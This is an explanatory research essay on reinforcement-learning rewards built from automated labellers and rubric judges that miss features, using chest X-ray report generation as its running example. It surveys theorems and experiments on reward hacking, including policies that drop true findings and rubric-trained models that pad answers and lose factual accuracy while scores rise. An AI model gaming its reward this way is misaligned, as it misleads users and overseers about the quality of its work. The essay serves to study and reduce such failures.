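# Rewards built on automated labels that miss features

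## How an automated label becomes a reward, and where a feature can drop out

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing an output for each input, and the score is called the reward. A few lines of code can compute the reward in arithmetic or chess. Reports, summaries, software and pictures are good or bad in many ways at once, and people cannot grade them fast enough. For example, in *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026) trained a model on 74,000 examples with eight attempts at each, so a single pass produced 592,000 attempts to score.

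Developers therefore hand the scoring to a second program. Here, a labeller is any program whose labels or verdicts become the reward. It may be hand-written text rules, an object detector that runs on generated pictures, or a test suite that executes generated code. It may also be a judge, which is a language model that grades outputs, often against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as "answers the question" or "names its sources". Some developers also train a reward model, which learns from people's preferences or existing labels to score new outputs.

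All these programs respond to some features of good work and not to others. An omitted feature is one that matters to the people the policy serves but is not reflected in the labeller's output. The trained policy may then neglect the feature, meaning that it fails to attend to it, report it or preserve it. A theorem on omitted attributes gives conditions under which omission leads to neglect.

### One finding, from image to update

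Suppose a chest X-ray shows a mildly enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and a little fluid around the left lung (a pleural effusion). The radiologist wrote, "Heart is mildly enlarged. Small left pleural effusion." The policy has to write such a report from the image alone, and the radiologist's text serves as the reference.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, describe a current system of this type, ARIVE. Its reward has four parts, one of which compares labels. For each image the policy writes five reports. A labeller called CheXbert turns each of them into 14 labels, one for each of 14 common observations, and does the same with the reference. The reward is then the F1 score, a measure of how well the two rows of labels agree:

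F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) counts the observations that are positive in both reports, FP (false positives) those that are positive only in the policy's report, and FN (false negatives) those that are positive only in the reference. ARIVE also gives rare observations extra weight, but this example uses equal weights. Suppose two of the five reports mention both the heart and the fluid, while three mention only the fluid. The first two score 1, and the other three score 2/3 because each has one true positive and one false negative.

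Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses these scores to update the policy. To calculate each report's advantage, it subtracts the group's mean score from the report's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.16, so the two reports that mention the heart get an advantage of about +1.22 and the other three get about −0.82. The update makes the words of the above-average reports slightly more probable for this image, and those of the below-average reports slightly less. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keep the change small.

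The policy learns only from differences between scores within the group, so it learns nothing when all five are equal. It receives one number per report, with no separate feedback about the heart. In this part of the reward, the heart affects that number only through a label.

### What CheXpert, CheXbert and RadGraph extract

The 14 observations come from *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), which released a collection of Stanford Hospital X-rays and a rule-based labeller of the same name. Twelve are abnormalities, among them cardiomegaly, pneumonia, fracture and pleural effusion. The other two are "Support Devices", such as catheters, and "No Finding". The labeller searches the report's Impression section, a short summary of the main findings, for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. It then applies grammatical rules to decide whether each mention is negated or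 uncertain, and counts a mention as positive if no rule fits. It merges the mentions to label each observation as positive, negative, uncertain or, if the search found no mention, blank.

That output does not include severity or side. It has a single label for uncertainty, which applies only when the wording is explicitly uncertain. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) points out that rule-based labellers depend on markers such as "possibly" and cannot distinguish one type of uncertainty from another.

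In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) replaced the rules with a neural language model. They trained it first on the rule-based labeller's output and then on a small set of reports that radiologists had labelled by hand. CheXbert can handle misspellings and phrasings that the rules miss. But it still fills in the same 14 boxes with the same four answers, so a mildly enlarged heart and a massively enlarged one get the same label. The labels can give at most a weak hint of a condition outside the list. If all 14 boxes are blank, including "No Finding", the report may describe something that has no box.

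Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) built RadGraph to extract more from a report than a fixed list of 14 conditions allows. It marks words as anatomy or as observations, and sorts the observations into definitely present, uncertain and definitely absent. It then links the marked words by three relations: one observation suggests another, an observation belongs to a body part, or one word modifies another. For example, "mildly" modifies "enlarged", which belongs to "heart", so RadGraph records the degree of enlargement. Musinguzi and colleagues use the overlap between two such sets of marked words as the factual part of their reward. By design, RadGraph leaves out the clinical context and history in other sections of the report. Like CheXpert and CheXbert, it takes only text as input, not the X-ray.

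### Four places where the finding can vanish

The source record may never mention the feature. Radiologists write for a clinical purpose and leave out what isn't relevant to it. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) describes an intensive care case in which the film shows an enlarged heart but the report doesn't mention it, because the condition has little clinical relevance for the patients who have such films taken. In another case, the radiologist described the heart in the detailed Findings section but not in the Impression, and the labels came from the Impression alone. Similarly, a customer-service model that learns from a help desk's typed records would miss safety warnings that staff gave by telephone.

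A feature may drop out because the label set has no entry for it. Huang and colleagues present a case whose reference report calls the heart "mildly enlarged" and describes calcium in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. ARIVE's report calls the heart enlarged but leaves out "mildly" and the calcium. None of the 14 labels covers either detail, so the label-matching reward is the same with or without them. ARIVE's separate RadGraph reward can register both, and a single case cannot show why the policy left them out. Similarly, a software test suite that checks only return values doesn't measure readability, so tangled code passes if it returns the right values.

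The detector may miss a feature even when that feature is on its list. CheXpert has a label for cardiomegaly, but its rules search for "the heart" or "heart size" and not for "heart" on its own. Smit and colleagues show that CheXpert therefore leaves the label blank for "heart is mildly enlarged", while CheXbert marks it positive. An object detector that scores generated pictures fails in the same way when it misses a bicycle half hidden by a hedge, even though "bicycle" is on its list.

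The scoring rule may count an unmentioned finding as absent. A blank label means only that the labeller found no mention of the finding, but computing an F1 score requires a yes or a no. In *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) state that they count uncertain labels as positive and blank ones as negative. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings, and entered every unmentioned finding as absent before a judge graded the list. They observe that, for a radiologist, leaving a finding unmentioned establishes neither its presence nor its absence. Developers don't have to make this conversion. *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2019), which already used the CheXpert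 labeller as a reward, kept "absent mention" separate from "negative" and assigned a probability of disease to each outcome. The same problem could arise outside medicine. Suppose a program checks a restaurant assistant's answers against an allergen database. If the program counts an empty "nuts" field as "no nuts", the assistant loses points for correctly warning that a dish contains nuts.

What the policy learns depends on where the feature drops out. If the labeller misses the heart in both the reference and the policy's reports, all five reports in the worked example score 1. Every advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing about whether to mention the heart. The result is worse if the radiologist never mentioned the heart and the blank counts as negative. The two reports that mention it then each have a false positive and score 2/3, while the other three score 1. The advantages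 are about −1.22 and +0.82, which reverses the sign of the original update and pushes the policy away from a true statement. A detector that catches only some wordings has a subtler effect. When the reference says "cardiomegaly" and CheXpert's rules catch it, a report that says "heart is mildly enlarged" scores as though it had left the heart out, so training favours wording the rules can match.

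### Omission, false credit and random noise

The unreported heart is a hidden positive, a case where the feature is present but the label does not record it. A feature's label rate is the share of its true cases that the labels record, and its omission rate is one minus the label rate. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) measured the omission rate for three chest findings in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*. They treat omission as a one-sided error, because they assume that labels can miss true findings but that every positive label is correct.

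The policy can also receive false credit, which is reward for something its output does not contain. CheXpert's rules give a positive cardiomegaly label to the sentence "heart size is slightly larger but still within normal range". If the reference heart is enlarged, a generated report with that sentence earns credit for a finding it denies. The reward in *DobicVLM* (2026) leaves more room for false credit, because 30% of it depends on the share of listed anatomical terms that appear in the report. A report earns credit for the term "cardiac silhouette" whether it calls the heart normal or enlarged, and whether or not that is correct.

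Random label errors have no consistent direction, so they largely cancel out over many images. In the VisualCheXbert study, Jain and colleagues list the ordinary sources of such errors: labelling slips, borderline images, and radiologists who set different thresholds for the same diagnosis. These errors weaken the training signal towards correct reports, but they do not reverse it as long as they are random and right labels outnumber wrong ones. A second reader or a larger dataset is therefore a sensible fix.

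Adding more intensive-care reports does not fix omission if they all leave out the heart for the same reason. The fix has to add information that the labels lack, or at least stop counting a blank as a judgment about the heart. Fixing false credit requires a stricter test of what the output asserts, which can work against the fix for omission. CheXpert illustrates this conflict because its defaults can produce both errors. It leaves a blank when a phrase is not on its list, which produces omissions, and assigns a positive when a mention fits no rule, which produces false credit. A developer could widen the phrase list until any sentence with "heart" and a word for "large" counted as cardiomegaly. This would correctly label "Heart is mildly enlarged", but it would also mislabel more sentences about hearts of normal size.

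### Four remedies and the question between them

Researchers have proposed four remedies for omission. Richer annotation adds entries, severity grades and better detectors so that the labels record more features. In human verification, people examine the outputs, or the X-ray itself, and correct the labeller's mistakes. A reward ensemble combines the scores of several reward models or judges into one reward, so that one may catch a feature another misses. The fourth remedy leaves the labels unchanged but treats a missing label as unknown instead of "no" during training, with a statistical correction for the positives hidden among the blanks.

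Supporters of these remedies disagree about whether developers can repair an omission using only the labels, the programs that produce them and the models trained on them. The alternative is an outside check, meaning evidence about quality that comes from neither the labeller nor anything trained on its labels. For the enlarged heart, the answer seems to depend largely on where the finding dropped out. A better text detector can recover it from a report that contains the words "heart is mildly enlarged", but not from an intensive-care report with no mention of the heart. Even the statistical correction that Kobayashi and colleagues propose requires someone to know or estimate how common the finding really is.

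## When an omitted feature is neglected, and when it survives

A policy may keep mentioning the enlarged heart even if the reward does not depend on it. Researchers disagree about how long that can last. Some argue that if a fixed reward covers only part of what people want, a policy trained on it far enough must eventually sacrifice the rest. Others hold that a partial reward is often good enough, as long as it rises and falls with real quality in ordinary cases and training stays close to those cases. Both sides have proved theorems, which are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Which theorems apply in practice depends on which assumptions fit the way developers train real models.

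### A fixed reward and what it leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot that can change them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources restrict how much of them the world can hold at once. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world to increase a proxy, a stand-in objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and has no incentive to preserve the others.

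Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value four attributes equally: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy, partly because well-being is so hard to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement. It could then take this path:

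| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy (first two) | True utility (all four) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises at every step, while true utility rises and then falls. Early on, trading diversity for revenue raises true utility, because raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100 units, while cutting diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13. By the third row, the trade lowers true utility, because giving up the last whole point of diversity adds only 0.07 to revenue. True utility there is still no lower than at the start, so the whole net loss comes from the last 1% of the proxy's rise.

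Theorem 1 in the paper shows that if the robot's changes settle at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. The proof is by contradiction. If the system settled with diversity above its floor, the robot could lower diversity slightly and spend the freed resource on revenue. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so the earlier state could not have been final.

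Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and point out that the final state may not be bad. In the example, a system that started at (1, 1, 1, 1) would go from a true utility of 4 to 14.1, even though it would end with no diversity or well-being.

Theorem 2 adds two conditions to guarantee harm. First, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, so no amount of revenue can make up for an endless loss of well-being. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to make things very bad. Under these conditions, a robot that fully optimises any fixed, incomplete proxy ends below any chosen level of utility. Compactness is also necessary for the guarantee. Without it, a robot can push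 some incomplete proxy to its limit while true utility keeps returning to a decent level.

These results hold for any optimisation method, but they assume that optimisation runs to completion, that nobody revises the proxy, and that the attributes compete for one resource. Real training usually departs from all three assumptions. Developers stop runs early and patch rewards between runs, and many omitted features use very little of any shared resource, as the word "mildly" does in a chest X-ray report.

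### No signal, competition and penalty

A policy can neglect a feature because of competition for a resource, because training provides no signal about the feature, or because the reward penalises it.

The case of no signal fits a model by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, of GRPO training with an unreliable checker. Outputs are either good or bad, and the checker accepts good ones at one rate (the true positive rate, TPR) and bad ones at another (the false positive rate, FPR). The direction of learning depends only on the difference:

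J = TPR − FPR

If J is positive, good outputs take over and errors in the checker only slow this down, while if J is negative, bad outputs take over. When J is zero, neither kind systematically gains on the other. Rad and colleagues found the same switch at zero when they trained a small language model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards.

Now let "good" mean that a report mentions the enlarged heart. If no label registers the heart, the checker accepts reports that mention it and reports that don't at the same rate, so J is zero. The reward then gives a policy that mentions the heart in 40% of its reports no push to change that rate. A policy that never mentions the heart would not learn to do so even with a perfect checker, because GRPO reinforces only what the policy already produces at least occasionally.

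An omitted feature that has survived can still be lost once the policy earns reward for something else. In the model, when several outputs earn equal reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives an equation that explains why. In the simplest version of its setting, the upward push on an output equals its advantage multiplied by its current probability. Suppose the policy reports "effusion and enlarged heart" 10% of the time and "effusion" alone 30% of the time, and the reward counts only the effusion. Both reports have the same advantage, but the push on the shorter one is three times as strong, so its lead grows. The policy eventually stops reporting the enlarged heart, even though it was never penalised for doing so. This account is simplified because it treats each report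 as a separate option, whereas in a neural network, reinforcing one report also makes similar reports more likely.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives the most general argument about competition, in the form of a proof. It adapts Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result in economics that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In the AI version, the policy divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns to each. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the reward, rather than the designer's real objective, explains the policy's behaviour. A quality that the evaluation omits has an effective weight of only (1 − λ) times its true weight, while a covered quality also gets λ times its weight in the reward.

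Suppose two qualities each have a true weight of 1, and the reward covers only one of them, also with a weight of 1. With λ at 0.5, the effective weights are 1 for the covered quality and 0.5 for the other. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the policy puts 80% of its effort into the covered quality and 20% into the uncovered one, while the designer would want an even split. The total value is only about 5% lower than with an even split. With λ at 0.9, the split becomes 99 to 1 and the loss grows to about 23%. Wang and Huang prove that the uncovered quality never gets more effort than it should, and gets strictly less when the qualities respond to effort in the same way.

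Wang and Huang present their axioms as ones that no alignment researcher should deny, and finite effort is indeed hard to deny. But their model also implies that every unit of effort spent on one quality is lost to the others. That is plausible for a coding agent with limited time, which can either tidy its code or get one more test to pass, but less plausible when the same work improves both qualities. Wang and Huang allow for this, writing that an uncovered quality can "free-ride" on a covered one. For example, a policy that has to examine the edge of the heart to detect fluid may also pick up the heart's size. In their analysis, such overlap reduces neglect but eliminates it only when the overlap is perfect.

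Wang and Huang also predict that competition gets worse as AI agents acquire more tools, because each pair of tools that interact adds at least one quality to check. If all pairs interact, ten tools bring at least 55 qualities to check, and twenty bring at least 210. Coverage then shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. They leave testing this prediction to future work.

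### When the labels make a true statement costly

When a blank label counts as "no", the reward penalises mentioning the unlabelled finding. Mentioning a finding then raises the expected reward only if the policy's confidence in it is high enough.

For one image and one finding, let p be the probability that the finding is present given the image, and let c be the finding's label rate. Assuming the labels contain no false positives, the label is positive only if the finding is present and the source record mentions it, which has probability pc. The reward is 1 if the policy's report matches the label and 0 otherwise.

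Expected reward for mentioning the finding = pc

Expected reward for leaving it out = 1 − pc

Mentioning the finding has a higher expected reward than omitting it only if pc is greater than 1 − pc, or equivalently if p exceeds 1/(2c). With complete labels (c = 1), the policy should mention anything that is more likely present than absent. With c = 0.6, p must exceed about 83%. With c at 0.5 or below, the policy should never mention the finding. Kobayashi and colleagues measured omission rates of 11% to 44% for three chest findings, so all three label rates are above one half, though the lowest is only 56%.

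The result agrees with the model of GRPO. On images where the finding is certainly present, the reward accepts a report that mentions it at rate c and a report that omits it at rate 1 − c, so J equals 2c − 1 and changes sign at the same point, c = 0.5. In that model, errors only slow learning down when J is positive, but this does not hold for images where the finding is uncertain. If c is 0.6 and the finding is 70% likely, pc is 0.42, which is below 0.5, and training teaches the policy to leave out something that is probably there.

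The derivation also assumes that c is the same for every image. Radiologists are more likely to leave out subtle findings, so the average label rate can be safe while the rate for subtle findings is not. Suppose half of all enlarged hearts are severe, with a label rate of 0.9, and half are mild, with a label rate of 0.4. The overall rate of 0.65 is comfortably safe, but a policy that can tell severe cases from mild ones gets the most reward by never mentioning the mild ones.

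A developer can move the threshold by changing the rewards. If a match on a positive label earns 3 points and a match on a negative label earns 1, mentioning the finding earns more on average once pc exceeds one quarter. At c = 0.6, that happens when the finding's probability exceeds about 42%. But with the same rewards, the policy would report a fully recorded finding at a probability of just over 25%, which produces many false alarms. The developer needs to know c to choose the rewards well, and can't work it out from the labels alone.

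The effect of a penalty can also persist after the faulty labels are fixed. Once the policy has stopped mentioning mild enlargement, none of the reports it samples contain the finding, so a corrected reward has no mention of it to reinforce.

### When a partial reward is good enough

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe a cleaning robot whose proxy reward can safely omit one room but not two. The robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, any plan that scores higher on the proxy has at least one more of those two rooms clean. The most it can lose is the kitchen, which is worth no more, so the true value never falls when the proxy rises. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom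 and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much to the owner. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. As a rule of thumb, an omission is harmless if everything omitted is, taken together, no more important than any single thing included.

The same test applies to labels that ignore severity. If the three rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is still safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks the attic and the bedroom together above the kitchen alone.

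"Safe" in this sense describes the total outcome across all features. The robot whose proxy covers the attic and the bedroom may never clean the kitchen, but the owner is still better off than with no cleaning. That may be fine for a household, but a good average does little to help a patient whose one important finding is the omitted one.

Even this limited safety disappears when the robot can act at random. One policy might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom gives the first policy 1 and the second 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives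 every policy the same value. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, but a useful unhackable proxy does exist for any finite set of distinct policies.

Language models choose their words at random from a distribution, so the unfavourable case of this result applies to them. However, the formal setting is narrower than real training, with finitely many states and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. More important, the theorem shows that a badly ranked pair of policies exists, but not whether training would ever move from the better one to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

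Shang and colleagues analyse which outputs gain probability during training with policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, and conclude that some reward errors do no harm. An error on an output that the policy almost never produces has little effect. A wrong score also usually doesn't matter if it is below the policy's initial average. Some errors even help. A mediocre output that the policy produces often can gain so much probability that progress stalls for a very long time, and a reward that wrongly scores this output low helps the policy avoid the stall.

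The proof that low scores are usually harmless excludes the best possible output, which may well be a complete report that includes the hidden finding. Shang and colleagues also find that rewarding partly correct outputs can hold training back when the policy is much more likely to produce those than fully correct ones. A reward of 2/3 for mentioning the fluid without the heart could have this effect. Their theory uses a simple type of policy, a single input and exact gradients, but they also tested its implications on full-size language models. There, measures of reward quality that accounted for harmfulness usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

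A related result in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives the exact effect of using a proxy when a policy is trained to imitate its own successful attempts. The improvement from training on the proxy, divided by the improvement from training on true success, is the product of two numbers: how much more sharply the proxy separates one choice from another, and how well it correlates with real advantages under the starting policy. A proxy with a correlation of 0.6 that separates choices 1.5 times as sharply would deliver 90% of the improvement. A partial signal that separates choices clearly may therefore work nearly as well as a complete signal that separates them only faintly.

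### How a reference policy protects omitted features

GRPO's drift penalty compares the policy with a reference policy, usually the starting model. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the new policy favours outputs that were rare under the reference. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) both derive the policy that best balances reward against this penalty:

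new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If two outputs have equal reward, their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, so their relative odds stay the same as under the reference. If 40% of otherwise identical reports mentioned the heart before training, and the reward does not depend on whether a report mentions it, 40% still mention it at the optimum. The penalty thus prevents the crowding out that can happen without it.

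The penalty offers less protection when the reward is lower for reports that mention the finding. In the earlier example of an unreported heart, a report scored 2/3 if it mentioned the heart and 1 if it did not. The share of reports that mention the heart falls from 40% to 32% with β = 1, and to 2% with β = 0.1. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the two extremes. With an overwhelming penalty, the policy stays at the reference, and as the penalty vanishes, the policy maximises reward among the outputs that the reference could produce.

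Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a general theory on this idea. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective under some familiar pattern of behaviour. They therefore require only that the proxy and the true reward correlate positively, with correlation r, over the situations a reference policy encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times under normal driving. A policy trained only to raise average speed made automated cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

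Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the change in true reward. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, it reads:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's situations and actions have moved from those of the reference policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by half a standard deviation. If χ² is 0.36, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.175 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the lower bound on the change in true reward is −0.125 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen.

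The theorem assumes that the new policy never does anything the reference would never do. A language model technically meets this condition because it gives almost every text some tiny probability, but χ² can become enormous when training favours texts that were very rare under the reference. The developer must also know r, or have a cautious estimate of it, which requires some knowledge of the true reward. The guarantee applies to the total reward rather than to each feature. If quality is the sum of 14 independent and equally variable features and the proxy covers 13 of them, r is about 0.96, even though the proxy contains no information about the fourteenth.

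One experiment in the paper directly tests omission. In a simulated pandemic, a policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of its decisions. The reference policy had a true reward of −12.26. Training on the proxy with no penalty for departing from the reference policy lowered this to −29.57. With a penalty, the best policy reached −10.24, while a policy trained on the true reward reached −2.65. Staying near the reference prevented the damage but captured only about a fifth of the gain from training on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength, which a developer with an incomplete reward cannot do.

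The kind of restraint mattered too. Penalties on the policy's choice of action, the usual kind for language models, hardly improved on the reference in the pandemic simulation. A simulation of diabetes treatment shows how they can fail: giving slightly less insulin at each step looks like a small change, but over time it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the situations that the policy reaches. The two kinds of penalty differ for agents that act over many steps, but they are equivalent for a model that writes a single answer, such as an X-ray report.

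*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains the policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation with the proxy. Its lower bound on the true gain is tighter than the earlier one, but a little algebra shows that both become positive at the same point, so the new bound guarantees a larger gain only where some gain was already guaranteed. The worst case is unbounded in situations that the reference policy never visits. A variant gives better results when the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, but this helps only if someone has already listed the feature that the proxy omits.

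Another difficulty in chest X-ray reporting is that the reference policy may itself neglect the finding. Developers usually train it to imitate radiologists' reports, and Kobayashi and colleagues argue that such models inherit the omissions in those reports. A penalty for drifting from the reference policy would then preserve the neglect.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, combine the two views in one model. They prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless its designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They also prove that, with the right limit on optimisation, even a proxy that carries very little information can improve on the starting point, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Both results depend on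 strong assumptions. For the first, they assume that the agent knows its environment perfectly and that knowing the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, doesn't help predict the value of another. For the second, they show that some suitable proxy and limit exist, but not how to find them for a reward that a developer already has.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, which also depend on limits. One forbids the robot to change any attribute that the proxy leaves out, so gains on a suitable proxy are real gains. The other lets the person replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. In the content example, the designers would start with revenue and engagement and reconsider at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four attributes matter equally. Replacing the proxy works if the robot wastes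 nothing and moves slowly enough between revisions, and if the designers can track diversity and well-being even though neither is in the proxy.

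## The case for richer annotation

Limits on training can contain the damage from an incomplete reward, but they don't add what the reward misses. Supporters of richer annotation want to add the missing features to the labels. For chest X-ray reports, this could mean a new entry for calcium in the aorta, or four grades of heart enlargement instead of a yes or no. It could also mean an explicit penalty for describing a catheter that isn't there. New entries do little when the source record never mentions the feature, as with the intensive-care reports that leave out the heart.

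Most of the evidence comes from rubrics, because adding a criterion to a rubric takes one sentence of plain English and no new detector. For the same reason, rubrics are where richer annotation should be most likely to work.

### What a rubric leaves out of the reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the usual recipe. For each prompt, a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, which it sorts into essential, important, optional and "pitfall" items. A judge then decides whether each criterion holds for a given response. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn those verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

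reward = (points of desired criteria that hold + points of undesired criteria that do not hold) / (all points, ignoring signs)

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever, and the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains when to seek urgent care | +5 |
| Advises giving fluids often | +3 |
| Recommends aspirin | −2 |

A short, accurate answer that explains when to seek urgent care but omits fluids scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A long answer covers both points and avoids aspirin, but falsely adds that antibiotics cure every fever. It scores 10/10. Accuracy is not on the list, so the false claim does not lower the score. GRPO then reinforces the long answer over the short one.

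Adding a fourth criterion, "makes no false statements", worth 4 points, reverses the ranking. The short answer now scores 11/14, or 0.79, and the long one 10/14, or 0.71.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) give a general version of this argument in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter, whether or not the rubric lists them. The training update that the rubric produces then differs from the one that true quality would produce by at most the total weight of the unlisted criteria, multiplied by a factor that depends on the policy. Adding the accuracy criterion reduces that total weight by 4 points.

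This is only an upper limit, so lowering it does not guarantee a better update. If a rubric omits both thoroughness and brevity, the errors from the two omissions may partly cancel, and adding only thoroughness could make the update worse.

### When accurate grading still favours worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the effects of training a policy hard against rubrics of this kind. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection generated by language models. In each domain, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both judges with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training. The strong judge agreed with the panel on about 92% of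 criteria, and the weak one on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

A policy can score well because the judge makes mistakes or because the rubric has gaps, and Mahmoud and colleagues used two comparisons to separate these causes. To measure judge error, they kept the responses and the rubric fixed and changed the judge. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share of false credit rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Typically, the judge gave false credit because it accepted half of a two-part requirement, inferred a statement that the response never made, or accepted a response that only addressed the right general topic.

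To find gaps in the rubric, the study compares verdicts from the same panel with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it graded by the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the responses on separate qualities, from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
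|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The untrained model also won the comparisons made without the rubric in the other three runs. The trained model came closest in science with the strong judge, where it won 37.6% of comparisons. The strong judge roughly halved the overall decline in medicine and cut it by about four fifths in science, but did not eliminate it.

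Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted 12,956 rubric criteria from 500 prompts by what each one requires the judge to check. Presence-based criteria, which reward a response for containing something (such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X"), held 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which cover errors and unwanted content, held 8.6%. During training, satisfaction of the presence-based criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the absence-based ones fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

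This seems to support richer annotation, because the qualities that declined were the ones with little weight. But a policy can learn to meet a criterion without improving the quality it stands for. Criteria that call for a safety disclaimer had 8.4% of the weight, and the rate at which the policy satisfied them rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the panel's rating for safety fell slightly. The rate for criteria that required correct statements also rose a little, from 36.2% to 39.1%, while factual correctness overall got worse. Those criteria had only 3.6% of the weight, so a larger share might have helped more.

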